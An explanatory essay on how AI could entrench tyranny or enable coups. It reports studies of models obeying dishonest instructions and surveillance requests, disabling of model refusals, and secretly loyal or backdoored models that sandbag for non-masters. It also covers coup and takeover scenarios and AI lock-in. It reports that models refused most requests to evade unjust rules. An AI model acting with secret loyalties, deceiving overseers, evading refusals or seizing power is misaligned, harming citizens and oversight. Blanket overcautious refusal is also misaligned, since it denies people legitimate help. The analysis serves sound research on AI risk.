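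A ruler who only wants to prevent such gatherings does not need to know anyone's opinions. Phone records show who meets whom, and people find it harder to fake their movements than their views. Disloyalty is harder to detect among generals and ministers, who carry out most successful coups, because they have the strongest reasons to hide it and plenty of practice at doing so. Automated monitoring may therefore protect a ruler least well against them.

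### Whether machines carry out dishonest instructions

Egypt's sultans bought slave soldiers called Mamluks from distant countries because foreigners with no local families seemed likely to be loyal. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the country. AI systems could likewise seize power from a ruler who relied on them or, less drastically, refuse his orders.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and machines directly in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. In one experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions telling someone else how to report die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. Some of the instructions were to cheat as much as possible. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people, who earned more if they complied, and to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet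 and Llama 3.3. Another experiment used income reports, where cheating reduced a tax that went to the Red Cross.

People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Warnings about honesty made the models less compliant but usually did not stop them from cheating. The most effective warning explicitly banned the exact form of cheating and came at the end of the user's instructions, and a dictator is unlikely to add such a warning to his own orders.

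The same researchers found that people behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. In two more experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, some people reported their own die rolls, while others delegated the reports to software in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
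| Chose examples for the software to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

This result may matter more for tyranny than the models' obedience. An official who would never sign an order to shoot demonstrators might ask a system to keep a square clear and avoid thinking about how it would do so.

Köbis and colleagues tested only small lies told for small sums, and all four models date from 2023 or 2024. Human refusal also depends heavily on the setting. In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were the highest-voltage electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat told them to continue. The gap in refusal between people and models could therefore be much smaller when an officer stands behind the person receiving the order.

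### Surveillance requests and hidden instructions

Newer models have been tested on requests closer to repression. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT's public website with 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance. The chatbot gave substantive help with 33 of them (60%), and helped with 40 of another 55 (73%) worded to get past its safeguards. Across both sets, it helped with 80% of requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only 44% of those about disinformation and censorship.

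The percentages describe only this list of requests, because Hussain did not choose a representative sample and made most requests only once. OpenAI also did not disclose which version of the model was answering. Many of the answers do not show that ChatGPT would knowingly assist a secret police, since the same request might have a legitimate purpose, such as setting up a shopping centre's camera network. But a secret police could divide its work into many such ordinary tasks. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to China and that had been used to debug a tool that searched social media for human-rights demonstrations.

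Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested whether models will press a ruler's views on other people, using *AuAu*, a benchmark of authoritarian leanings. They tested 17 models from China, Russia, Europe and the United States, counting four training stages of one model separately. When the models discussed statements from psychological questionnaires in their own words, they took the authoritarian side between 15% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. But when they answered 1,000 realistic requests to write about politics, every model expressed authoritarian views in fewer than 8% of its answers. Scores on multiple-choice questionnaires had almost no correlation with those answers, so these scores are poor predictors of how a model will behave in use.

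The researchers then added a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views. Operators of AI services routinely give models hidden instructions for many purposes. Fifteen of the 17 models became more authoritarian, often dramatically. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and YandexGPT 5 did not change, which nobody has explained. So models can resist such an instruction, but a ruler who wanted to use one for propaganda would have had many to choose from.

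Liu and colleagues found that some models already refuse requests that an authoritarian government would want refused. They gave ten models the same requests about political activity in China, a foreign democracy and an imaginary country. The Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the activity concerned China. These models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the organisers wanted to support the government peacefully. This matches what researchers have found about human censors, though the experiment cannot show whether Chinese regulations caused the pattern.

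The models were cruder than those censors in one respect: they also refused some criticism that would not help anybody organise. A government that relied on them would learn less about its citizens' complaints. The most restrictive models were also not the hardest to circumvent. Still, the experiment shows that an AI's refusal does not necessarily protect people from a tyrant. A chatbot that refuses to help plan a march makes it harder for people to gather, unlike the soldiers in Leipzig, whose refusal to act made it easier.

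### Engineers and suppliers

A common objection is that AI would only change whom the ruler depends on, because people would still have to write the software, repair the drones and keep the data centres running. These people could also refuse, and they would be harder to replace than militiamen.

A ruler who relied on AI would still need people to run it, but probably far fewer of them. Suppose a ruler replaced 100,000 security staff with 1,000 engineers and spent the same amount on pay. Each engineer could earn a hundred times as much as the officers had. The engineers would also work far from the people they harmed, so none of them would have to look at a crowd and recognise a cousin. However, 1,000 people who control everything can conspire more easily than 100,000 who each control a little, and Svolik's figures suggest that a ruler should fear them. If the engineers also decided whom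 the machines obeyed, one of them might make the machines loyal to himself. AI could therefore leave the population powerless while the ruler remained at risk from insiders.

A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if the other suppliers refuse as well. Google employees protested against their company's work on Maven, the American military programme whose software later helped to rank targets in Iran, and Google's contract ended in 2019. Hussain notes that the programme continued without Google. General Xu's refusal likewise did not stop his army.

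Companies often have a commercial reason to help rulers with repression. Beraja and colleagues followed facial-recognition companies after their first security contract from a prefecture that had just had high unrest. Within two years the companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. Winning such a contract also made a company three times as likely to start exporting.

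The strongest part of the objection is that rulers depend on foreign suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and a dictator elsewhere cannot arrest either company's staff. But chips keep working for years after delivery, so a foreign boycott might weaken a regime only slowly. It would hardly affect a ruler who had stocked up beforehand and was planning a massacre or a coup, which takes days. Rulers would depend even less on foreign suppliers if AI systems learned to do the engineering, and a ruler whose government controlled the whole supply chain would not depend on them at all.

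### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could instead build AI systems that disobey a ruler who breaks the law. In principle, this could be a better safeguard than human conscience. Copies of a model behave much more alike than soldiers do, so if one copy reliably refused to fire on a crowd, a million copies would refuse too, and no one would have to be the first to disobey. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals in the *AuAu* test suggest that developers can train at least some resistance into a model.

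A model would have to refuse almost every time, though, because a ruler could keep restarting it and repeating the order, and unlike a colonel, it would not remember having refused. If it refused an illegal order in 90% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the ruler would have a 90% chance of getting it to comply at least once within 22 attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.90).

The model would also need to identify unlawful orders, and the law in force may not be a reliable guide. East German officials treated shooting people who fled over the Wall as legal, so a system that followed the law in force would have fired on them. After reunification, German courts convicted border guards for such shootings, on the ground that no law could justify them.

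Current models tend to defer even to bad rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) created 1,290 short cases about people who want help getting around a rule. Some rules were reasonable, for comparison. The others were unjust or absurd, came from an authority with no right to impose them, or deserved an exception. One case involved a journalist under an authoritarian censor. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests to evade the rules that did not deserve obedience. Their responses engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, so a failure to recognize those reasons does not fully explain the refusals.

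Pattison and colleagues tested private users who wanted to break rules, not rulers who wanted to enforce them. A model that is strict about rules might also refuse to help a president cancel an election. But if it cannot distinguish a legitimate authority from a usurper, it may uphold the usurper's rules as soon as he announces them. A model trained to judge legitimacy for itself might instead disobey an elected government that it wrongly judged illegitimate.

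Even a model with perfect judgement could protect people only while its refusals stayed in place. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues largely disabled refusal in 13 openly available models by suppressing a single pattern in their internal activity. A government that has a copy of a model can retrain it in secret or switch to a more obedient one. Built-in refusal therefore works best against a ruler who depends on somebody else's system and cannot alter it. If he controlled the system, the only resistance would come from the people he needs to modify it.

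## Seizing power with AI

A ruler who already controls a state could use obedient AI to stay in power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could also use it to take over a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects.

They make no claim about how many such people would try. A leader might want personal glory or the triumph of an ideology, or might sincerely believe that leaving power with others will end in catastrophe. They think the person most likely to seize power would start out wanting much less than a whole country. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the lead author called coups a greater danger than AI-assisted bioterrorism. He argued that very many people want power and hardly anyone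 wants everybody dead, though he had not studied the comparison in depth.

### What counts as an AI-enabled coup

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. Ordinary military coups need soldiers, but often very few. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

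Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explained on the AXRP podcast how a tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the rest don't find out that they outnumber it. Most soldiers dread fighting their own comrades, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Coup plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the senior commanders and declare that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others agree.

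AI could make seizing power easier. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of a military's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Democratic backsliding is slower and works mostly through legal means. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and gradually moves power into his own office. If he removes the last effective check, political scientists call the result an executive coup, but its exact date is hard to identify. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could speed up backsliding even if no coup follows.

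An observer might not be able to tell a coup from an AI takeover while it was happening, because robots surrounding a parliament would look the same whether they were following a general's orders or pursuing their own goals.

### Singular loyalty

Davidson and colleagues call an AI workforce "singularly loyal" if its makers have openly built it to obey one leader or a small group. With such a workforce, the leader would no longer need people who might refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be singularly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But they fear that leaders will get such systems anyway through a series of decisions that each look defensible.

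Suppose an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers say these would hurt productivity. If no law forbids planting a hidden loyalty in the next model, the system will do it when asked.

Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. Davidson pointed out on the podcast AXRP that no one has expected drones to check whether their orders are legal, so a president could present simple obedience as the way things have always worked. He thinks a robot army that answered only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text rules it out.

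These robots could assist a coup without being trained for one. Davidson and colleagues consider it more likely that an army would deploy systems that had never encountered a coup in training and happened to keep obeying orders during one. AI systems usually have less information than people about recent events, so a leader plotting a coup could improve his chances by feeding them false reports of an emergency. He could also search for a legal loophole that human officers would never take seriously but the machines would accept.

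### Secret loyalty

A secretly loyal system appears to serve its users or its country while it works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a model behave abnormally when it encounters a rare trigger, such as a code word. The secretly loyal systems they describe would pursue their master's interests flexibly, as a human spy does.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term more broadly, for any model that someone has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. They sort loyalties, as summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by how widely the loyalty is active and how much freedom the model has in acting on it. At one extreme, a model inserts one specific flaw into a program when it sees a certain phrase. At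 the other, it decides for itself in every conversation what would help the actor it serves. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about loyalties that are broad in at least one of these respects.

Researchers have already trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models, and audits that examined only the models' behaviour failed to detect them. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a released model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This resembles a secret loyalty, though it was apparently accidental and is far less serious than helping Musk seize power. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

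In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk. They worry that AI will take over this work. A chief executive whose engineers are all obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would help build the next, until the company's models were designing weapons. An army that inspected those weapons thoroughly might still be too late, because the loyalty would have been introduced several generations of models earlier.

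*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* responds to the likely objection that secret loyalties are just the old worry about AI systems with hidden goals. One difference is that somebody wants the secret loyalty to be there. Everyone at the company has a reason to look for a goal the model picked up unintentionally, whereas the person who planted a loyalty may be in charge of the search. But a plot also leaves evidence that an accident does not, such as doctored training data or an incriminating instruction to an engineer.

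### Exclusive access and the number of copies

A third danger is that a few people might gain exclusive access to AI that far surpasses human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning strategy and persuading people. If everyone had such systems, rivals could keep each other in check. This danger does not require anyone to put AI into the army or the civil service.

To show how large this advantage could be, Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies of a human-level system the largest AI company could run by 2030.

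| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 | 100 million |
| Operations per second for each chip | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Share of that capacity in use | 40% |
| Total operations per second | About 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Operations per second in one human brain | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Copies (total divided by one brain) | 1 million to 10 billion |

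An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker puts in about 1,800. Each copy would therefore work almost five times as many hours as a human worker, which makes the whole AI workforce equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people.

The chip forecast comes from the research group Epoch AI, and the range of estimates for the brain comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The calculation also assumes that AI will get as much thinking out of each operation as a brain does, that every copy runs at human speed, and that the company uses all its computing power to run copies rather than train new models. Davidson and colleagues think the number of copies is more likely to be at or above the top of the calculated range than at the bottom, because they think recent progress supports the lower estimates for the brain and they expect AI to become more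 efficient than people.

The argument depends heavily on where in this range the true figure falls. Worldwide, the equivalent of about 20 million people work full-time in research and development. The lowest figure in the range is a quarter of that, and the highest is 2,500 times that. A private staff of five million experts would greatly help a plotter, but the rest of the world could plausibly match it. A billion strategists also would not produce a plan a billion times better than one strategist would.

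Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why so few companies might control this workforce. The cost of competing at the frontier keeps rising. A government might merge the leading projects into one for security. And once AI can do AI research, the leading project might widen its lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. That would be nine times the previous pace, and a competitor four months behind would be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

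*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that accelerating growth can make a leading economy increasingly large relative to its rival, even if its lead in time stays the same. If two economies double every year and one is six months ahead, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. But if each doubling takes half as long as the last (twelve months, then six, then three, then six weeks), the leader is twice as large as its rival after 18 months and almost five times as large four and a half months later.

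Davidson and colleagues acknowledge evidence on the other side but consider it weaker. One dataset of the most expensive models lists four developers up to 2020 and more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, so poorer competitors can often catch up within a year or two. Rivals might also steal a finished model.

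Access to AI models could also narrow inside the leading company. Developers keep versions of their models without the usual safety restrictions for research, and a chief executive could demand unlimited, unmonitored use of one. Employees have access today because the company needs them to do the research. If AI did that work, the company could revoke their access.

### How the three dangers combine

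Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional scenario. In 2030, the US government appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run a single national AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, so no human colleague sees what he asks for. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, and an AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to detect the loyalty, and the army deploys these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

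Open obedience inside the project made the secret loyalty possible, and exclusive access gave Reeves both the idea for it and the means to hide it. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. A secretly loyal model could do its best work for its master and deliberately perform worse for everyone else, so only he would have access to its real abilities even if millions of people used it. It could also give his opponents bad advice.

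Seizing power is easy for Reeves in the story because he has a monopoly, an army full of robots and no suspicious colleagues. If he didn't have a monopoly, another developer might discover the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think that competition among several companies would make a coup much less likely, but that the risk would remain serious.

### How a head of state could do it

In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch and demands that the systems put his directives first. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let him go ahead. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. Cheap AI labour lets this one use them fully, above all against the president's opponents. The AI systems also replace people who might have leaked or quietly ignored an order.

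A confrontation with a foreign power then gives the president a reason to automate the army quickly, with himself at the top of the chain of command. After that he may need very little violence. Davidson told AXRP that such a president would probably want to keep looking legitimate. He would ignore one check on his power after another, and he would use drones to send protesters home rather than shoot them. He might dismiss or jail the occasional official who refused to cooperate, and eventually everyone would understand that nobody could stop him.

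This president does not need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. Davidson thinks loyal military systems could be enough by themselves to seize power. He is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without them, and expects a leader who had it to use it mainly to get loyal systems into the army.

If the robots would not obey, the president might hack them. In another scenario by Davidson and colleagues, only he and a few officials can use the most advanced hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks many of the army's machines, disabling some and using others to impose martial law. To hack so many at once, he would need them to share weaknesses, which is more likely if one project's AI designed most of them.

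In another version, which needs no robots, a small group of commanders hacks an AI adviser that most officers rely on, so that it tells them all at the same time that the coup has already succeeded. The hacked adviser serves the same purpose as a captured radio station, but the announcement comes from a source that each officer has learned to trust.

### How the head of an AI company could do it

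Companies have little history of staging coups in powerful countries. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. A manufacturer attempting this would need soldiers to operate the weapons and other suppliers to join the conspiracy. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI supplier would not need other suppliers' help.

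That supplier's chief executive could wait until the army had deployed the systems secretly loyal to him and then give the order. Davidson and colleagues also describe a takeover that does not involve the army. A company fully automates its AI research, replaces its staff and invents years' worth of technology in months. It earns and raises trillions of dollars, which it spends on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build a swarm of tiny drones, which "neutralise" key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands more drones patrol the capital.

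For most of this scenario, the company does nothing that looks like preparing a coup. Davidson and colleagues think it would be riskier and less plausible for a company to build a secret army from the start than to build up its industry openly and convert it to military use when challenged. They expect opposition, but major antitrust cases can take years, and American law allows monopolies that do not behave anti-competitively.

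A company that kept growing faster than the rest of the economy could eventually buy most of what the country owned and effectively become its government without fighting. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their analysis. If every purchase was lawful, the takeover would fall outside the definition of a coup, though citizens might be little better off than after one.

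### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for coups, enforce them by technical means, and give enough people the access and information to notice a violation. Almost all of these measures depend on people who might later want to remove them.

| Safeguard | What it would do | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
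| Behaviour rules in a developer's "model spec" | Train AI to obey the law and refuse to plant loyalties or bypass security | The developer's leaders |
| Terms in government contracts | Restrict how officials use the AI | The developer and the government, by agreement |
| Legislation | Make safeguards compulsory | The legislature, or a leader who controls it |
| Outside audits for secret loyalties | Look for hidden aims in the model, its training data and its code | A developer that withholds access |
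| Shared control of military AI | Prevent any one person from commanding enough force for a coup | A head of state with emergency powers |
| Wider access to advanced AI | Let legislators, auditors and staff check what leaders do | Developers, or a government that centralises AI |

The technical measures are aimed mainly at the most senior insiders. A developer could give separate teams control of different stages of training, have several people review all the code, and avoid making unrestricted models. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that any later tampering could be detected. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty planted before the model was finished, so audits also need the training records. Developers should also keep and review logs, because a single request for help with lobbying looks innocent, and a suspicious pattern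 might emerge only over months.

Buying military AI from several suppliers gives less protection against a coup than it seems to. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's robots and 10% were enough for a coup, any one company's robots would suffice. Having four suppliers also makes it more likely that at least one is compromised. This arrangement protects the state only if the other robots, or human soldiers, will resist. A rule that machines must stay passive in a constitutional crisis would therefore help a plotter who controlled a small share of them, because the rest would not intervene.

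Relying on governments to guard against secret loyalties in AI models poses a different problem. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* observes that in the United States, the only agencies positioned to monitor models for such loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that build them. A president who benefited from a secret loyalty could tell inspectors not to investigate it. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms on its own, but it can threaten to switch to a more accommodating supplier. Davidson and colleagues want the legislature to have technical experts too, which would help if it were willing to use them against the president.

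They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but still expect the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. Removing an effective, inexpensive measure is hard to justify and may make people suspicious. Many leaders are also opportunists who would never plan a coup but might carry one out if they had an easy chance, so a modest obstacle could be enough to stop them.

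Davidson and colleagues also hope for broad agreement, since everyone has a reason to prevent a seizure of power when nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt one. This is optimistic, because the president and the heads of the leading companies already know that their chances are better than other people's. Mutual suspicion may be a more reliable motive, since a president has good reason to inspect a company that could overthrow him, and the company has good reason to deny him a robot army.

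### Missing capabilities, rivals and factories

No AI system today could replace an army or run a ministry without people. Davidson and colleagues say their argument concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025. They note that many researchers and industry leaders think AI may surpass human experts within five or ten years, and argue that safeguards must be in place by then. They also cite a 2023 survey of experts whose median dates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the milestone was defined.

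The scenarios depend on different advances. A president who seizes power with obedient drones needs reliable autonomous weapons but no superhuman planner, while a chief executive who conquers a country with weapons from his own factories needs nearly every advance at once. Davidson told AXRP that AI's persuasiveness had surprised him, but he expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics because developers can't quickly check during training whether a political plan worked.

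Another objection is that rivals would use their own AI to resist. This is the best reason to doubt the company scenario, since the state starts with the army, the police and the ability to cut off the company's electricity. The state might act too late, however, if the company was far enough ahead and hid enough of its progress. Ordinary citizens can also make a country ungovernable after a successful coup. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society had stopped cooperating. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse, but it would have to do so quickly, because power stations and hospitals would depend on those people until they were replaced.

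The need for physical force is hardest to meet by building a new army in secret. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 with mass production. But someone must first build the factories, and outsiders can see the land, materials and large amounts of power they use. Someone who killed a government's leaders with drones would also still have to govern the country. Taking over weapons that the state has already bought avoids most of these problems, so each autonomous weapon an army deploys increases the danger of a coup by someone without factories.

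### Losing power to the AI

Anyone who seizes a country with AI has to trust the AI not to keep the country for itself. A plotter who knew that his systems had goals of their own would be foolish to give them an army, and Davidson and colleagues agree that obvious misalignment would make a coup less likely. But safety researchers most fear misalignment that nobody notices. A president who wrongly believed that his robots were loyal would still stage his coup, and it might well succeed for a while before the machines replaced him.

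The risk that an AI will betray the person using it deters only people who take that risk seriously, and someone bold enough to overthrow a government may not. A coup attempt could also make an AI takeover easier. A comment under the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to let the AI seize power for him, and could not easily have other people supervise it because he would be hiding the plan from them.

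Making AI more trustworthy would not remove the risk of a coup. Davidson told AXRP that technical work on alignment mostly affects whether the president or the AI systems rule after a coup, and that it makes a coup more likely only to the extent that people know alignment has been solved. A public announcement that AI had become safe to rely on would please nearly everyone, but it could also encourage a president who had been waiting for that assurance to attempt a coup.

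## Whether a totalitarian order could last forever

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, argued that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived largely because their leaders grew old and their countries had neighbours. A dictator who used AI to seize a country would still face both limits. A tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe only if it covers the world and does not end, so the danger depends on whether technology could remove both.

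### Successors and neighbours

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Nobody conquered the Soviet Union or China, yet both became much less brutal after their dictators died. Stalin's successors greatly reduced the killing of Soviet citizens after 1953. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

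In both countries the same party stayed in power. According to *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. A new leader who had lost faith in that effort could therefore abandon it without losing his position.

Successors lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. A regime could hide this from its future leaders by cutting them off from the world, but Caplan thought it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. In excerpts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he concluded that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" and that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

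North Korea is an awkward case for this account. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice and kept most of its control, even though the country has fallen far behind neighboring South Korea economically. Nuclear weapons and Chinese support have so far protected the regime from the consequences.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more at 5%, a figure he repeated on Econlib. In the chapter, he lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease in that time, and raised it to 25% if only one country is left. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality changes his estimate less, to 3% if parents are free to use it as they like and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. He acknowledged that these numbers involve guesswork, but they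 show that he worried most about the loss of independent countries, since his estimate is 250 times higher if only one is left than if their number does not decrease.

80,000 Hours used what it calls a highly simplified calculation to estimate a less than 1% chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or forever. This does not conflict with Caplan's estimate, which would also include a world tyranny that fell after 1,500 years.

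### The odds of lasting a thousand years

A regime with a constant 1% chance of collapse each year has about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.99<sup>1000</sup>). To have an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.07%, or one in 1,443.

Real totalitarian regimes have done worse than 1%. The table counts only the years in which each regime was roughly totalitarian, so the Soviet and Chinese entries end with the deaths of Stalin and Mao, although both Communist parties stayed in power.

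| Regime | Years | What ended its totalitarian period |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 36 (1917–1953) | Death of the leader |
| Fascist Italy | 21 (1922–1943) | Defeat in war |
| Nazi Germany | 12 (1933–1945) | Defeat in war |
| North Korea | 78 (since 1948) | It continues |
| China | 27 (1949–1976) | Death of the leader |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 4 (1975–1979) | Defeat in war |

That makes five endings in 178 years, or 2.8% a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting a thousand years is less than one in a trillion. If a world government removed foreign armies as a cause, two endings would remain. The yearly risk would fall to 1.1%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years would rise to about one in 80,000.

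If technology also solved succession, the table would contain no endings. The risk could still be above zero, because even with a yearly risk of 1.7%, these regimes would have had about a one in twenty chance of getting through a combined 178 years without an ending. The sample is also tiny, North Korea accounts for almost half of the years, and many historians doubt that Mussolini's rule was ever fully totalitarian.

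Applying one constant risk of collapse to all regimes can mislead because regimes differ. Suppose nine regimes in ten have a 2% risk of collapse each year and the tenth has a 0.01% risk. The average risk in the first year is 1.8%, and a regime that always faced that risk would have about a one in 80 million chance of lasting a thousand years. But the durable regime has a 90% chance of lasting that long, so a regime picked at random has about a 9% chance. A history of short-lived tyrannies therefore doesn't rule out a future one that lasts.

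The risk of collapse may also change as a regime ages. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes eventual collapse certain, but a risk that keeps falling may not. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every fifty years, the regime has about a 37% chance of never collapsing. The risk could also rise with age, or jump whenever a leader dies.

### Storing a ruler's wishes

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could make a regime stable enough to last for millions of years. They assume AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say little about how likely anyone is to try to create such a regime.

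One of their examples of a ruler who wanted lasting influence is the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop the worship of every Egyptian god except the Aten. He gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but he could not make his successors want to follow any instructions he left. After his death, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments.

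Written instructions also leave gaps. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a technology invented since. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a ruler could store his values in a mind instead. An AI system could question him about difficult cases until it could predict his answers, or engineers might one day copy his brain into a computer. The AI or the copy could go on giving rulings after his death.

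Stored data decays, but errors can be corrected by comparing copies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that damage flips a given binary digit in one copy before the next check. With three copies, the majority value will be wrong 0.03% of the time. With eleven, it will be wrong about once in two billion checks. This works only if the damage to each copy is independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that no single earthquake can destroy them all.

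### Machines that judge and enforce

Error correction protects a system's values from damage, but not from the effects of learning. An AI system that enforces a ruler's wishes has to learn about a changing world. If its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, new experience might shift them.

Finnveden and colleagues propose that the regime keep an untouched copy of the original system and restart it for every important decision, so that it has no time to drift. The regime could give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders. If they reached different verdicts, something irrelevant must have influenced them, and they could discuss the case until they agreed. Less experienced systems could supervise more experienced ones, and the regime could frequently reset its ordinary AI workers to a thoroughly tested state. *Preparing for the Intelligence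 Explosion* suggests a simpler method, in which a regime could take a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

If a question still divided the copies, the regime could choose a safe answer and keep the question away from them in future. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that fewer new questions arose. Even an incoherent set of values might survive if nobody was free to examine it.

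All of this requires loyal AI, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime that already dominated the world would face an easier version of this problem. It would not need superhuman systems, it could ban faster or cheaper AI systems that were disloyal, and it could study its own systems for as long as it liked. Those systems would not have to share the ruler's values exactly, since he might still prefer them to a long line of human heirs.

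A loyal AI workforce would help most rulers stay in power more than a cure for aging would. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, because most dictators lose power in other ways. But Stalin and Mao died in office, so the average may understate how much a longer life would extend a totalitarian ruler's time in power. According to 80,000 Hours, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

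### A world without rivals

Finnveden and colleagues' claim about millions of years depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up an institution and equipping it to defend itself. One country might reach a similar position alone if it became far stronger than all the others. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that turns into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Nobody knows whether any country will gain such an advantage. Without it or a worldwide agreement, a regime would still have rivals.

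Rivals can change even a very closed society. During its long isolation, Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but it took them up again after American warships arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outside rivals, unless it encountered another civilisation in space.

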